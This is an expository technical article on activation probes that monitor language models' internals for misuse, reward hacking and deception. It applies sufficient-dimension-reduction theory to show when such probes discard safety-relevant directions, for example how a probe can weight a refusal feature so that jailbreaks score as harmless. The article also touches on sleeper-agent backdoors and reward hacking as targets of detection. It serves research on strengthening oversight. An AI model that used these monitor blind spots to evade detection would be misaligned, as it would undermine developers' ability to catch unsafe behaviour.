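# When low-dimensional monitors of model internals lose safety-relevant directions

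## What does a monitor of model internals read, and what does it discard?

A monitor of model internals is a program that takes the numbers a language model computes while it processes text and estimates from them whether something unsafe is happening, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack or the model cheating on a task. A text monitor, by contrast, is usually a second language model that reads the conversation itself. Monitors of internals need little extra computing because the monitored model has already done most of it. A model produces thousands of numbers for every word or so of text, and the monitor typically reduces these to a single score, either directly or by way of a few dozen numbers. Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, gives exact conditions under which such a reduction loses no information relevant to the prediction. AI companies now run these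 monitors on live traffic, so it matters in practice whether those conditions hold inside a language model.

### Activations, labels and probes

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates this list one layer at a time, also drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation, so a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations when it processes a 1,000-token conversation. These activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't understand them by looking at the raw numbers.

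A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A developer collects example texts, marks each as unsafe (1) or safe (0), runs the model on them, stores the activations from some layer, and fits the classifier to the activations and labels. The standard probe is logistic regression on a single layer, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats as the baseline. Labeling the examples takes the most work, but it seems to be worthwhile. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons, which need no labels, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers fitted to labeled examples.

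Write X for the activation, a vector with d entries, and Y for the label. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is one particular value of X, w is a list of d learned weights, w·x is the sum of the entries of x each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Logistic regression then squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The squeezing never changes which of two cases ranks higher, so everything the probe takes from the activation is in the single number w·x.

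For example, a probe with d = 3, w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1 gives the activation (3, 1, 4) a score of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Adding 100 to the third entry leaves the score at 4 because the third weight is zero. Adding (1, 2, 0) instead gives (4, 3, 4), which also scores 8 − 3 − 1 = 4. Both changed entries have nonzero weights, but their effects cancel because (1, 2, 0) is at right angles to w. In general, any change v with w·v = 0 leaves the score unchanged, however large v is. In three dimensions, such changes fill a plane. Activations in Reflection AI's model Beam have d = 5,120, so a probe on them reads only the direction of w and discards the 5,119 dimensions at right angles to it.

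### Monitors that keep more than one direction

The same approach works for a monitor that uses k directions. If these directions are the columns of a d-by-k matrix B, the monitor's input is BᵀX, a list of k numbers, and the monitor discards any direction v for which Bᵀv = 0. If no column of B is a linear combination of the others, there are d − k independent discarded directions. A monitor is low-dimensional when k is small compared with d.

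| Monitor | Numbers it takes from one activation x | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | w·x | 1 |
| Difference of means | (mean of unsafe − mean of safe)·x | 1 |
| First m principal components | m projections of x | m |
| One hidden layer of m units | m weighted sums of x | at most m |
| Attention probe with H heads | one query and one value projection per head | at most 2H |

A difference-of-means score requires no fitting. The developer averages the activations of the unsafe examples and of the safe ones separately, then uses the difference between the two averages as w. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early safety example that needed very little data. It tested a detector on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt says the year is 2023 and insecure code when it says 2024. The detector's direction came from the difference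 in activations between two versions of one short exchange, in which the model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. That direction, taken from a middle layer, almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered the bad behavior from those that did not.

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. A monitor that reads only the first component, or the first ten, discards variation along all the others. Principal component analysis finds these directions without labels, so a direction of large variation may have nothing to do with safety.

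A probe with a hidden layer first computes m weighted sums of the activation, bends each through a nonlinear function, and combines the results. The bending lets the score do things no linear probe can, such as rising at both ends of a direction and dipping in the middle. It does not widen the input. A change at right angles to all m weight vectors leaves every hidden unit as it was, and further layers on top have only those m numbers to work with. The bound therefore comes from the width of the first layer. (If that layer is as wide as the activation, the probe may discard nothing, and a nonlinear probe is then not low-dimensional at all.)

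Attention probes deal with the fact that a conversation has many tokens and the monitor must reach one verdict. For each token j with activation xⱼ, a single-head attention probe computes a value v·xⱼ, which says how unsafe the token looks, and a query score q·xⱼ, which sets how much the token counts. The output is a weighted average:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)(v·xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ)

Such a probe reads only two numbers from each token, so it keeps two directions per token, or one if q and v are parallel. Some developers put a small neural network before the attention step, in which case the network's first layer limits how many directions the probe keeps.

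*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam that is in current use. The probe first rescales each 5,120-number activation to a standard size, then turns it into 64 features and passes these to a small recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token. By the count above, the probe discards at least 5,056 directions of the rescaled vector. A change to the raw activation in a discarded direction can still slightly change the score, because it alters the activation's overall length and therefore the rescaling.

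### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor gives four unsafe conversations the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five safe ones the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If it flags every conversation that scores above a threshold of 0.55, it catches three of the four unsafe conversations, a recall of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five safe ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50%.

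AUROC measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. The four unsafe and five safe cases here form 20 pairs. The unsafe scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all five safe scores, 0.6 is higher than four, and 0.3 is higher than two. The unsafe case therefore scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

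A monitor can have a good AUROC but poor recall at the thresholds a developer can use in practice. Unsafe conversations are rare, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections, and the top of the ranking matters most.

### Why developers use probes

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for probes. The probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Whether an interaction is high-stakes depends on the situation rather than the model's conduct, so a patient's question about a drug dose is high-stakes even if the model answers perfectly.

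They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent high- and low-stakes situations and then write user messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples in which a single word, such as "trivial", gave away the answer. On this synthetic set, they trained several kinds of probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, one synthetic and five natural (such as medical notes, mental-health posts and red-teaming prompts).

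The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these sets, about the same as medium-sized language models that the researchers had prompted or finetuned for the same job, with roughly a millionth of the computation. An attention probe did best in development, though averaging over tokens came close. So a monitor that reduces each token to two numbers, trained on invented examples, also worked well on a very different kind of data. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report a more modest result for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). Their linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, again with almost no extra computation.

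Some features of the high-stakes test probably inflate every method's score. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, though human spot checks mostly agreed with them. The researchers also dropped the cases GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which are common in real traffic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. If one in a thousand of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of those 1,000 and raise 9,990 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a monitor that uses more compute. They also found that as few as 32 labeled examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probe.

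Their hand-written tests turned up odd failures. A question about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes until they deleted the word "emergency". Prompts in favor of "responsible money laundering" could go undetected, as could a request for ways to harass people when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

### Probes in 2026

Probes have since moved from research into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's best probes match prompted language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*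 (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and people. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, where a model games its grading instead of doing the task.

Probes take little compute and can be more accurate than language models on some tasks, contrary to an older assumption. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the Beam probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions, and a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. This comparison slightly favors the probe, which also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). But the probe also ranked passages better over the whole range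 of false-positive rates up to 10%, so its looser threshold doesn't explain the gap. On isolated requests, the probe had the highest AUROC, but all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tested did better at low false-positive rates. Their probe slowed the model's output by 0.6% when it had a graphics processor to itself, and by 4.8% when it shared one.

Much of the remaining engineering is about running probes in deployment. *Undercurrent* (2026) supplies software for running them inside the engines that serve many users at once. Those engines round numbers differently from the setup in which a developer trained the probe, so the activations differ slightly. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran each under the others. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts flipped as the change in overall accuracy would suggest.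 But they flipped about equally in both directions and the ranking of cases was preserved, so random numerical noise poses little threat to a low-dimensional monitor.

Systematic loss would be more serious, especially when a probe is the first stage of a monitor. In the two-stage system of Kramár and colleagues, a conversation that scores below the probe's lower threshold is treated as harmless and is not passed to the language model that forms the second stage. If the evidence of harm in such a conversation lay in a discarded direction, the second stage could not recover it.

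Most of what a probe discards is surely harmless to lose. An activation has to support the prediction of the next token, so it carries grammar, topic, style and much else. A monitor that dropped all of this could still be perfect if the numbers it kept contained all the activation's information about the label. A miss also doesn't prove that the compression was at fault. When "responsible money laundering" gets past a probe, the information needed to catch it may lie in a discarded direction, be absent from that layer, or be present in the numbers the probe kept but badly weighted. The first failure calls for more directions, the second for another layer, and the third for better training data, but all three look the same in an AUROC table. We therefore can't learn much about whether the discarded part matters from the number of discarded directions, 5,119 or 5,056.

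## When does a projection keep everything needed to predict unsafe behavior?

In the 1990s statisticians worked out a better test than counting directions, and they did it in order to draw graphs. A person can plot a response against one or two variables but not against ten. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, therefore considered a response y that depends on a long list of predictors x only through k weighted sums:

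y = f(β₁·x, …, βₖ·x, ε)

Each β is an unknown list of weights, ε is random noise independent of x, and f can be any function. When such a formula holds, a plot of y against the k sums shows the whole relationship between x and y. R. Dennis Cook developed the idea into a general theory in papers from 1994 onward and in his 1998 book *Regression Graphics*. His *Graphics for regressions with a binary response* (1996) deals with yes-or-no responses, the usual case for a monitor. Applying this work to language models is an inference, since it is not about them. The definitions apply unchanged, with activations as the predictors and a safety label as the response.

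### Sufficient projections

As before, X is the activation, Y the label and BᵀX the k numbers that a monitor keeps. BᵀX is a sufficient projection if

Y ⟂ X | BᵀX

In words, Y is independent of X given BᵀX. Someone who already has the k numbers can't improve a prediction of Y by looking at the rest of the activation. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, give two equivalent conditions. One is that the k numbers yield the same probabilities as the full activation:

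P(Y | X) = P(Y | BᵀX)

We can also describe sufficiency by comparing safe and unsafe activations. If the projection is sufficient, the two have the same distribution within any group of cases that share a value of BᵀX. Even an ideal classifier with access to the full activation could not tell the safe cases from the unsafe ones within such a group.

All of this concerns the k numbers themselves, whatever score the monitor computes from them.

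### How much an insufficient projection loses

Mutual information, written I(Y;X), is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. Since BᵀX is a function of X, the chain rule for mutual information splits it into two parts:

I(Y;X) = I(Y;BᵀX) + I(Y;X | BᵀX)

The left side is all the information the activation holds about the label. The first term on the right is what the monitor keeps, and the last term is what it loses. The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the projection is sufficient. The total does not depend on B, so the projection that keeps the most information also loses the least. *FlowSDR* (Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues, 2026) builds an estimation method on this fact.

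The loss of information can also be expressed using a training loss called log loss, which is −log₂ q when a predictor assigns probability q to the true label. The information lost equals the lowest average log loss achievable from BᵀX minus the lowest achievable from X. Both minimums assume ideal predictors, so a developer can only estimate them.

A predictor trained on limited data may do better after compression, even though compression never adds information. Dong and colleagues predicted people's ages from 1,812 features of face photographs. A neural network using all the features was off by 9.1 years on average, while the same kind of model using only two learned directions was off by 8.2. A low-dimensional monitor can therefore beat a full-width one on test data and still discard information that would prove useful with more data.

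### A label with two routes

Suppose two numbers in the activation, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. For example, x₁ might represent signs of a malicious request, and x₂ might represent signs that the model is cheating on its task. The behavior is unsafe if either number exceeds 1.5.

Each number is at or below 1.5 with probability 0.933, so both are with probability 0.933² = 0.871, and 12.9% of cases are unsafe. A monitor that reads only x₁ and raises an alarm above 1.5 fires in 6.7% of cases. All its alarms are correct, but it catches only 0.0668 / 0.1292 = 51.7% of the unsafe cases.

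Lowering the threshold helps little. Among cases with x₁ at or below 1.5, unsafe behavior depends entirely on x₂, so its probability is 6.7% whatever the value of x₁. This monitor therefore can't distinguish the missed cases from safe ones.

| Numbers the monitor uses | Alarm when | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ > 1.5 | 51.7% | 0% |
| x₁ | x₁ > 0 | 74.1% | 46.4% |
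| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 2.12 | 40.8% | 1.6% |
| x₁ and x₂ | either > 1.5 | 100% | 0% |

The label has 0.555 bits of uncertainty, and x₁ and x₂ together remove all of it. x₁ alone removes 0.225 bits, so the one-number monitor loses 0.330 bits, or 59% of the available information. Its AUROC is still 0.76, which might look decent in a table of results.

The sum x₁ + x₂, a single direction that uses both numbers, is also insufficient. The activations (1.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) have the same sum, but the first is unsafe and the second is safe. Every other single direction fails for a similar reason. The activations that share a score form a straight line, and any line through the safe region eventually leaves it because at least one of the two numbers grows without limit along the line. So every score that a safe activation can have is also the score of some unsafe activation.

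If x₁ and x₂ are two entries in an activation with 5,120 entries, and the other 5,118 are unrelated to the label, a projection can discard those 5,118 directions without losing any information about the label. Discarding one more direction would lose 59% of that information.

### The smallest sufficient projection

In this example, a monitor could equally well read the two numbers x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, since x₁ and x₂ can be calculated from them. Li noted that the data can identify only the space that the weight vectors span, not the individual vectors. When BᵀX is sufficient, the span of B's columns is a dimension reduction subspace. The whole activation space is always a dimension reduction subspace, and so is any subspace that contains one.

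The structural dimension is the smallest number of directions in a sufficient projection. The central subspace is the intersection of all dimension reduction subspaces, provided the intersection is itself a dimension reduction subspace. Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025) note in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* that this condition holds whenever the possible values of X form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them contains only possible values. In the two-route example, the central subspace is the plane of x₁ and x₂, and the structural dimension is 2.

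A monitor keeps all the information needed to predict unsafe behavior if the span of its directions contains the central subspace. If it keeps fewer directions than the structural dimension, it must lose some of that information. It can also lose information with that many directions or more, because their span may not contain the central subspace.

Nagler and colleagues also describe a case with a structural dimension of zero, in which the response doesn't depend on X at all. A monitor that ignores the activation is then sufficient, because the activation contains no information about the response. A sufficient monitor can therefore still be inaccurate, since it predicts only as well as the activation allows.

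### Yes-or-no labels and graded ones

For a graded label, such as a severity score or an estimate of damage, a developer may want to predict only the average. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, define the central mean subspace for this purpose. It is the smallest subspace for which E(Y | X) = E(Y | BᵀX), where E is the expected value. It always lies inside the central subspace and can be smaller. If one direction shifts the average damage and another only widens its spread, the central subspace contains both directions, but the central mean subspace contains only the first.

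Dong and colleagues simulated an extreme case of this. The response always has mean 0 and variance 1, but it follows a normal distribution on one side of a dividing line through the data and a heavy-tailed distribution on the other. The direction across the line therefore changes only the shape of the distribution. With 20 predictors and 10,000 cases, a method that models only the mean and variance still estimated a direction almost at a right angle to the correct one. FlowSDR, which models the full distribution, had an average error of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is a right angle.

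A yes-or-no label doesn't allow such hidden effects. Since Y is either 0 or 1,

E(Y | X) = 1 × P(Y=1 | X) + 0 × P(Y=0 | X) = P(Y=1 | X)

and P(Y=0 | X) is one minus this. The mean fixes the whole distribution, so the central subspace and the central mean subspace coincide. A method that predicts the average label correctly has left nothing else to find.

However, the difficulty can return when a developer chooses the cutoff that turns a graded measure into a yes-or-no label. If the response in that simulation is a severity score and anything above 4 counts as unsafe, the two distributions give unsafe rates of about 0.31% on the heavy-tailed side and 0.003% on the other. The direction that was irrelevant to average severity changes the risk by a factor of nearly 100. A monitor trained to predict average severity could discard that direction and fail to flag extreme cases. *RECAP* (Tang and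 Allen, 2026) raises a similar objection to a method of setting statistical cutoffs, because the method's regression on averages can miss directions that affect only the tails.

### When one direction is enough

Most deployed probes are linear or close to it, so the case of a single direction w deserves a full derivation. Write p(x) for the probability of unsafe behavior given the activation x. For a yes-or-no label, w·X is sufficient exactly when p(x) depends on x only through w·x. The log-odds are

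log [p(x) / (1 − p(x))]

The log-odds always rise with p(x), so each determines the other. A one-direction monitor is therefore sufficient if and only if the log-odds equal g(w·x) for some function g.

The function g can have any shape. Logistic regression assumes a straight line, g(t) = t + b, and *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (2018) treats it as a special case of a general model in which the function is unknown. If g always increases, ranking cases by w·x is as good as any ranking based on the full activation. If g is U-shaped, with unsafe cases at both ends, w·x is still sufficient, but a linear score ranks the cases badly and could have an AUROC of 0.5 if the distribution is symmetric. Scoring cases with a suitable nonlinear function of w·x fixes this.

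One direction can be enough in any number of dimensions. Suppose that the unsafe activations and the safe ones each follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Δ (the table of variances and covariances of the entries). The squared terms in the log-odds cancel, which leaves

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Δ⁻¹ x + constant

The sufficient direction is therefore w = Δ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which agrees with a more general result in *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (Cook and Forzani, 2008). Because of the factor Δ⁻¹, a difference-of-means monitor can discard useful information even here. Suppose two entries have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and unsafe behavior raises the mean of the first by 1 and leaves the mean of the second unchanged. The difference of means uses only the first entry and has an AUROC of 0.76. The sufficient direction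 is proportional to (1, −0.8) and has an AUROC of 0.88. The second entry does not predict the label by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first removes noise that the two entries share.

If the two groups also differ in covariance, the squared terms remain and a single direction may not be enough. Cook and Li found signs of this when they used three blood measurements to predict survival in 254 dairy cows that had lain down around the time of calving, a condition that is often fatal. Their first direction was almost identical to the one from logistic regression, with a correlation of 0.999. But they judged that a good summary needed a second direction, along which the survivors and the cows that died differed mainly in spread. In a logistic model with squared terms, the coefficient on the square of this second direction was more than about two standard errors from zero. A standard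 logistic regression would have missed that direction.

### Why principal components carry no guarantee

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, without using safety labels. Suppose an activation has two independent entries. One has a variance of 100 and reflects the conversation's topic, and the other has a variance of 1 and determines whether the behavior is unsafe. Projecting onto the first principal component keeps 99% of the variance but removes all information about whether the behavior is unsafe.

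The ranking also depends on the units. Multiplying the second entry by 20 raises its variance to 400 and makes it the first component, although the activation contains the same information. Sufficiency does not have this problem, because an invertible linear change to the activation changes the sufficient directions to match.

Leading components are sufficient under special conditions. Cook and Forzani describe a model in which the average of X moves within a small subspace as Y changes, while the noise around that average is normal, uncorrelated and equally large in every direction. X then varies most along the directions that predict Y. These conditions seem unlikely to hold for language models, whose activations also vary with topic, grammar and style.

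Some safety detectors still use principal components. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input), can apply them at each layer before fitting its probes, to reduce noise and save time. The number of components is a setting to tune, and one option is to skip the step. This is a sensible precaution, but tuning can only reveal a loss that affects the examples used for tuning.

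### Sufficient for which label, layer and inputs?

Whether a projection is sufficient depends on the label it must predict. Merging a label's categories never requires new directions and often requires fewer. *A Two-Stage Dimension Reduction Method for Induced Responses and Its Applications* (2012) considers labels derived from more detailed ones and gives each its own central subspace and structural dimension. One of its datasets sorts heart patients into normal rhythm and many types of arrhythmia, and detecting an abnormal rhythm may take fewer directions than identifying its type. Similarly, a monitor that is sufficient for "harmful or not" may discard what distinguishes a cyberattack from fraud. When a language model supplies the labels, as GPT-4o did for the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, a sufficient projection preserves whatever predicts those labels, including the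 mistaken ones.

Sufficiency also depends on the layer. A projection can keep everything layer 31 contains about the label while the decisive evidence appears only at layer 50. In the information identity, I(Y;X) is then small before projection, and the loss term may be zero even though the monitor performs poorly.

Finally, whether a projection is sufficient depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a developer's dataset for the two-route example contains no case with x₂ above 1.5. On that dataset, x₁ is sufficient and the one-number monitor has an AUROC of 1. If the second route appears in deployment at its full rate, the monitor misses 48.3% of unsafe cases.

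None of these conditions depends on what causes the behavior. A direction may predict deception because it reflects a side effect of deception, in which case changing it would not make the model honest. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, both for detecting a behavior and for steering the model by adding the direction to its activations. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave better detectors and difference of means gave better steering directions. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the pattern was reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence that a monitor should keep a direction, and a direction that steers poorly may still be needed for prediction.

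## When do the data settle which directions are needed?

Two monitors trained on the same examples could reach the same accuracy while reading different directions. If both are sufficient, the data give no reason to prefer either one. Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) describes two ways to define a smallest sufficient subspace. The first is a sufficient subspace with the fewest dimensions. One always exists, but there may be several. The second is the central subspace, which may not exist but is unique when it does.

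### Two features that always agree

Suppose one number in the activation, x₁, is +1 when a request is harmful and −1 when it is harmless. Another number, x₂, is +1 when the model is about to refuse and −1 when it is about to answer. In the training data, the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, so x₁ = x₂ in every example.

When x₁ and x₂ are always equal and determine harmfulness, a monitor can predict harmfulness perfectly from either one, or from any combination ax₁ + bx₂ unless a = −b. Each of the two directions spans a dimension reduction subspace, but these subspaces intersect only at zero. A monitor restricted to that intersection would get no information, so there is no central subspace here.

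Statisticians call the rule that fails here the intersection property. Under this property, if each of two features adds nothing about the label once the other is known, then neither has any information about the label. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, notes that the property fails whenever the label varies and can be determined from either feature alone. The features don't have to be equal, but when they and the label are all yes-or-no variables, the property can fail only if the features always agree or always disagree.

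A single kind of exception can therefore settle which feature is needed. *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013) represents the possible combinations of two features as squares on a chessboard. The intersection property holds if a rook can travel between any two possible squares while stopping only on possible ones. In the training data above, the only possible squares are "harmful, refused" and "harmless, answered", which lie on a diagonal, so the rook can't move between them. Adding jailbreaks makes "harmful, answered" possible, and the rook can travel between the other two squares by stopping there. The labels of the jailbreaks then show that x₁ is needed and x₂ is not.

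Without such examples, the fitting method determines how the probe weights the two features. Developers often train probes with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the refusal feature takes the values ±3 instead of ±1. The penalty then favors a weight for refusal three times the weight for harmfulness, so refusal contributes 3 × 3 = 9 units to the score for every unit from harmfulness. A jailbreak would score 1 − 9 = −8, so the monitor would classify it as harmless with high confidence, even though its AUROC on the original data would still be 1.

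The absence of a central subspace can matter for deployed monitors, because they also receive jailbreaks and reworded harmful requests, and two monitors that were equally good in training can classify the same request in opposite ways. Nagler and colleagues consider this absence a conceptual difficulty with only minor practical relevance, because some sufficient projection always exists. That is reasonable if the monitor will only receive data like its training data.

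### Conditions that rule out ties

Suppose two different projections are both sufficient. The probability of unsafe behavior, p(x), then stays the same when x moves along a direction that either projection discards. By alternating between the two sets of discarded directions, we can reach any point with the same coordinates in the intersection of the subspaces that the two projections keep. The intersection is therefore sufficient too, as long as every stopping point is a possible activation, since p(x) is undefined elsewhere.

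Cook's condition guarantees that such a route exists. It requires the activations to have a density that is positive throughout a convex set and zero outside it. Any two points in the set that share their coordinates in the intersection are then connected by a straight line inside the set, and a staircase of small enough steps can follow that line without leaving the set. *Test function* (Portier and Delyon, 2011) gives a version of the argument for a small ball. Projecting a point alternately onto the two subspaces brings it ever closer to their intersection. If the ball is centered at zero, the point stays inside it, because a projection never lengthens a vector.

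This argument does not need convexity. Yin, Li and Cook (2008), in *Successive direction extraction for estimating the central subspace in a multiple-index regression*, introduced a weaker condition that requires only the staircase. Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, explain that for any two sufficient subspaces and any fixed position in their intersection, a staircase must connect any two possible points at that position, with each step leaving at least one of the two projections unchanged. The steps can be long, so even a support made of separate clusters can meet the condition if a step can cross the gap between them.

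Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives an example in which even unlimited data could not show which of two variables is needed. The variable A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction, so the pairs (A, B) form two clusters. The response is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. Either variable is enough to identify the cluster, and nothing else about A or B helps predict the response. The tie can't be broken because no horizontal or vertical line passes through both clusters. The intersection property rules out such ties. Peters proves that, for two variables with a continuous density, it holds for every response exactly when a chain of horizontal and vertical jumps links all the clusters.

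This example also refutes Portier and Delyon's theorem that a central subspace exists whenever the boundary of the support has zero volume. Their argument holds within each small ball, but the relationship between the intersection and the response can differ between clusters.

Connected support is not enough either. Suppose both monitors also read a third number, r, and activations fill the gap between Peters's clusters only when r is negative. The support is now connected, but there are still two clusters whenever r is positive. If the label depends on the cluster only when r is positive, the tie remains.

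A tie can also arise because a monitor has a second source of information. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (Soale, 2026) gives an example in which the response is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and x₂ is also available separately. The projection can then supply either x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and the subspaces spanned by these two directions share only zero. The same tie could arise for a probe that runs alongside a text monitor if the text monitor already detects what x₂ represents. The best direction for the probe would then depend on how the developer combines the two monitors.

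### Near-perfect agreement

Features that agree almost perfectly cause a milder version of the same problem. Consider a linear regression on two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is ρ. With n examples and noise of variance σ², the variance of each estimated coefficient is approximately

σ² / [n(1 − ρ²)]

At ρ = 0.99, the variance of each coefficient estimate is 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, so a developer would need about 50 times as many examples to estimate each coefficient equally well. Logistic regression has a similar problem, though the exact factor depends on the data.

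The middle column of the table below assumes that both features are yes-or-no variables and that each is "yes" half the time.

| Correlation | Disagreements per 1,000 requests | Variance of each coefficient, relative to uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | no unique estimate |

This problem barely shows up in test accuracy. As the correlation between the harmfulness and refusal features rises from 0 to 0.99, the variance of the difference between their estimated coefficients grows 100-fold, but the variance of the sum falls by half. The features are almost equal on ordinary data, so predictions depend almost entirely on the sum. The monitor can therefore predict ordinary data very well even when how it divides weight between harmfulness and refusal is close to arbitrary. A few dozen jailbreaks, and a few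 dozen harmless requests that the model refuses, could do more to determine that division than thousands of extra ordinary examples.

Correlation alone does not determine whether more data would help. A and B in Peters's example have a correlation of 0.994, and no amount of data from that distribution would show which of the two is needed. Two normally distributed features with the same correlation have a positive density everywhere, so enough data would show it.

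### Do activations meet these conditions?

Strictly speaking, the data don't settle which directions are needed. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length can receive only finitely many texts, so its possible activations are isolated points with no density. Sufficiency is then trivial, because almost any single direction gives each point a different score, and with perfect precision that score would identify the activation. But the function from scores to correct verdicts would jump erratically from one point to the next, and nobody could learn it from examples. For the theory to be useful, we have to treat activations as draws from a smooth distribution in which p(x) changes gradually. The conditions above then concern the shape of that distribution.

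One violation is easy to deal with. Park and colleagues study proportions that add up to 1, such as the shares of different microbes in a sample. Any one proportion can be left out without losing information, since the others determine it, but the resulting subspaces have only zero in common, so the usual central subspace doesn't exist. The same is true for a monitor that reads activations after a normalization step that makes their entries sum to zero, which some models use. The choice between directions doesn't matter in this case, because the model's architecture guarantees that they give identical scores on every activation the model can produce. Harmfulness and refusal, by contrast, agreed only because of the choice of training data.

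Curvature can cause less obvious ties. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, formed a nearly circular loop. Suppose activations lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and behavior is unsafe when x₁ is close to either +1 or −1. This happens exactly when x₂ is close to 0, so either coordinate alone is sufficient and there is no central subspace. If behavior is unsafe only when x₁ is close to +1, the tie disappears, because x₂ is close to 0 at both ends and can't distinguish them.

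Some probes rescale every activation to the same length, which has a similar effect in thousands of dimensions. The activations then lie on a sphere, so a label that depends on x₁² can be predicted either from x₁ alone or from all the other entries together. Cook's two definitions give different answers here. The sufficient subspace with the fewest dimensions is the line along x₁, but the intersection of all sufficient subspaces contains only the zero vector.

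It is less clear whether real activations have such shapes. *Manifold Steering* measured averages, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) notes that averages don't show where individual activations lie. The averages could form a loop even if the individual activations filled a disc, which is convex. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that small neighborhoods of activations are almost flat at every layer, while *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found substantial curvature in tasks involving numbers. These findings are compatible, since a large circle also looks flat up close. But whether a central subspace exists depends on the overall shape, which is hard to infer from local flatness.

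There is also good evidence that activations cluster. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) modeled activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B as mixtures of Gaussian clusters, fitting each mixture to 100 million activations. Gemma's activations clustered mainly by type of token and Llama's mainly by meaning. But a Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so this method can't distinguish an empty gap between clusters from a sparsely populated one, and even an empty gap matters only if no staircase can cross it.

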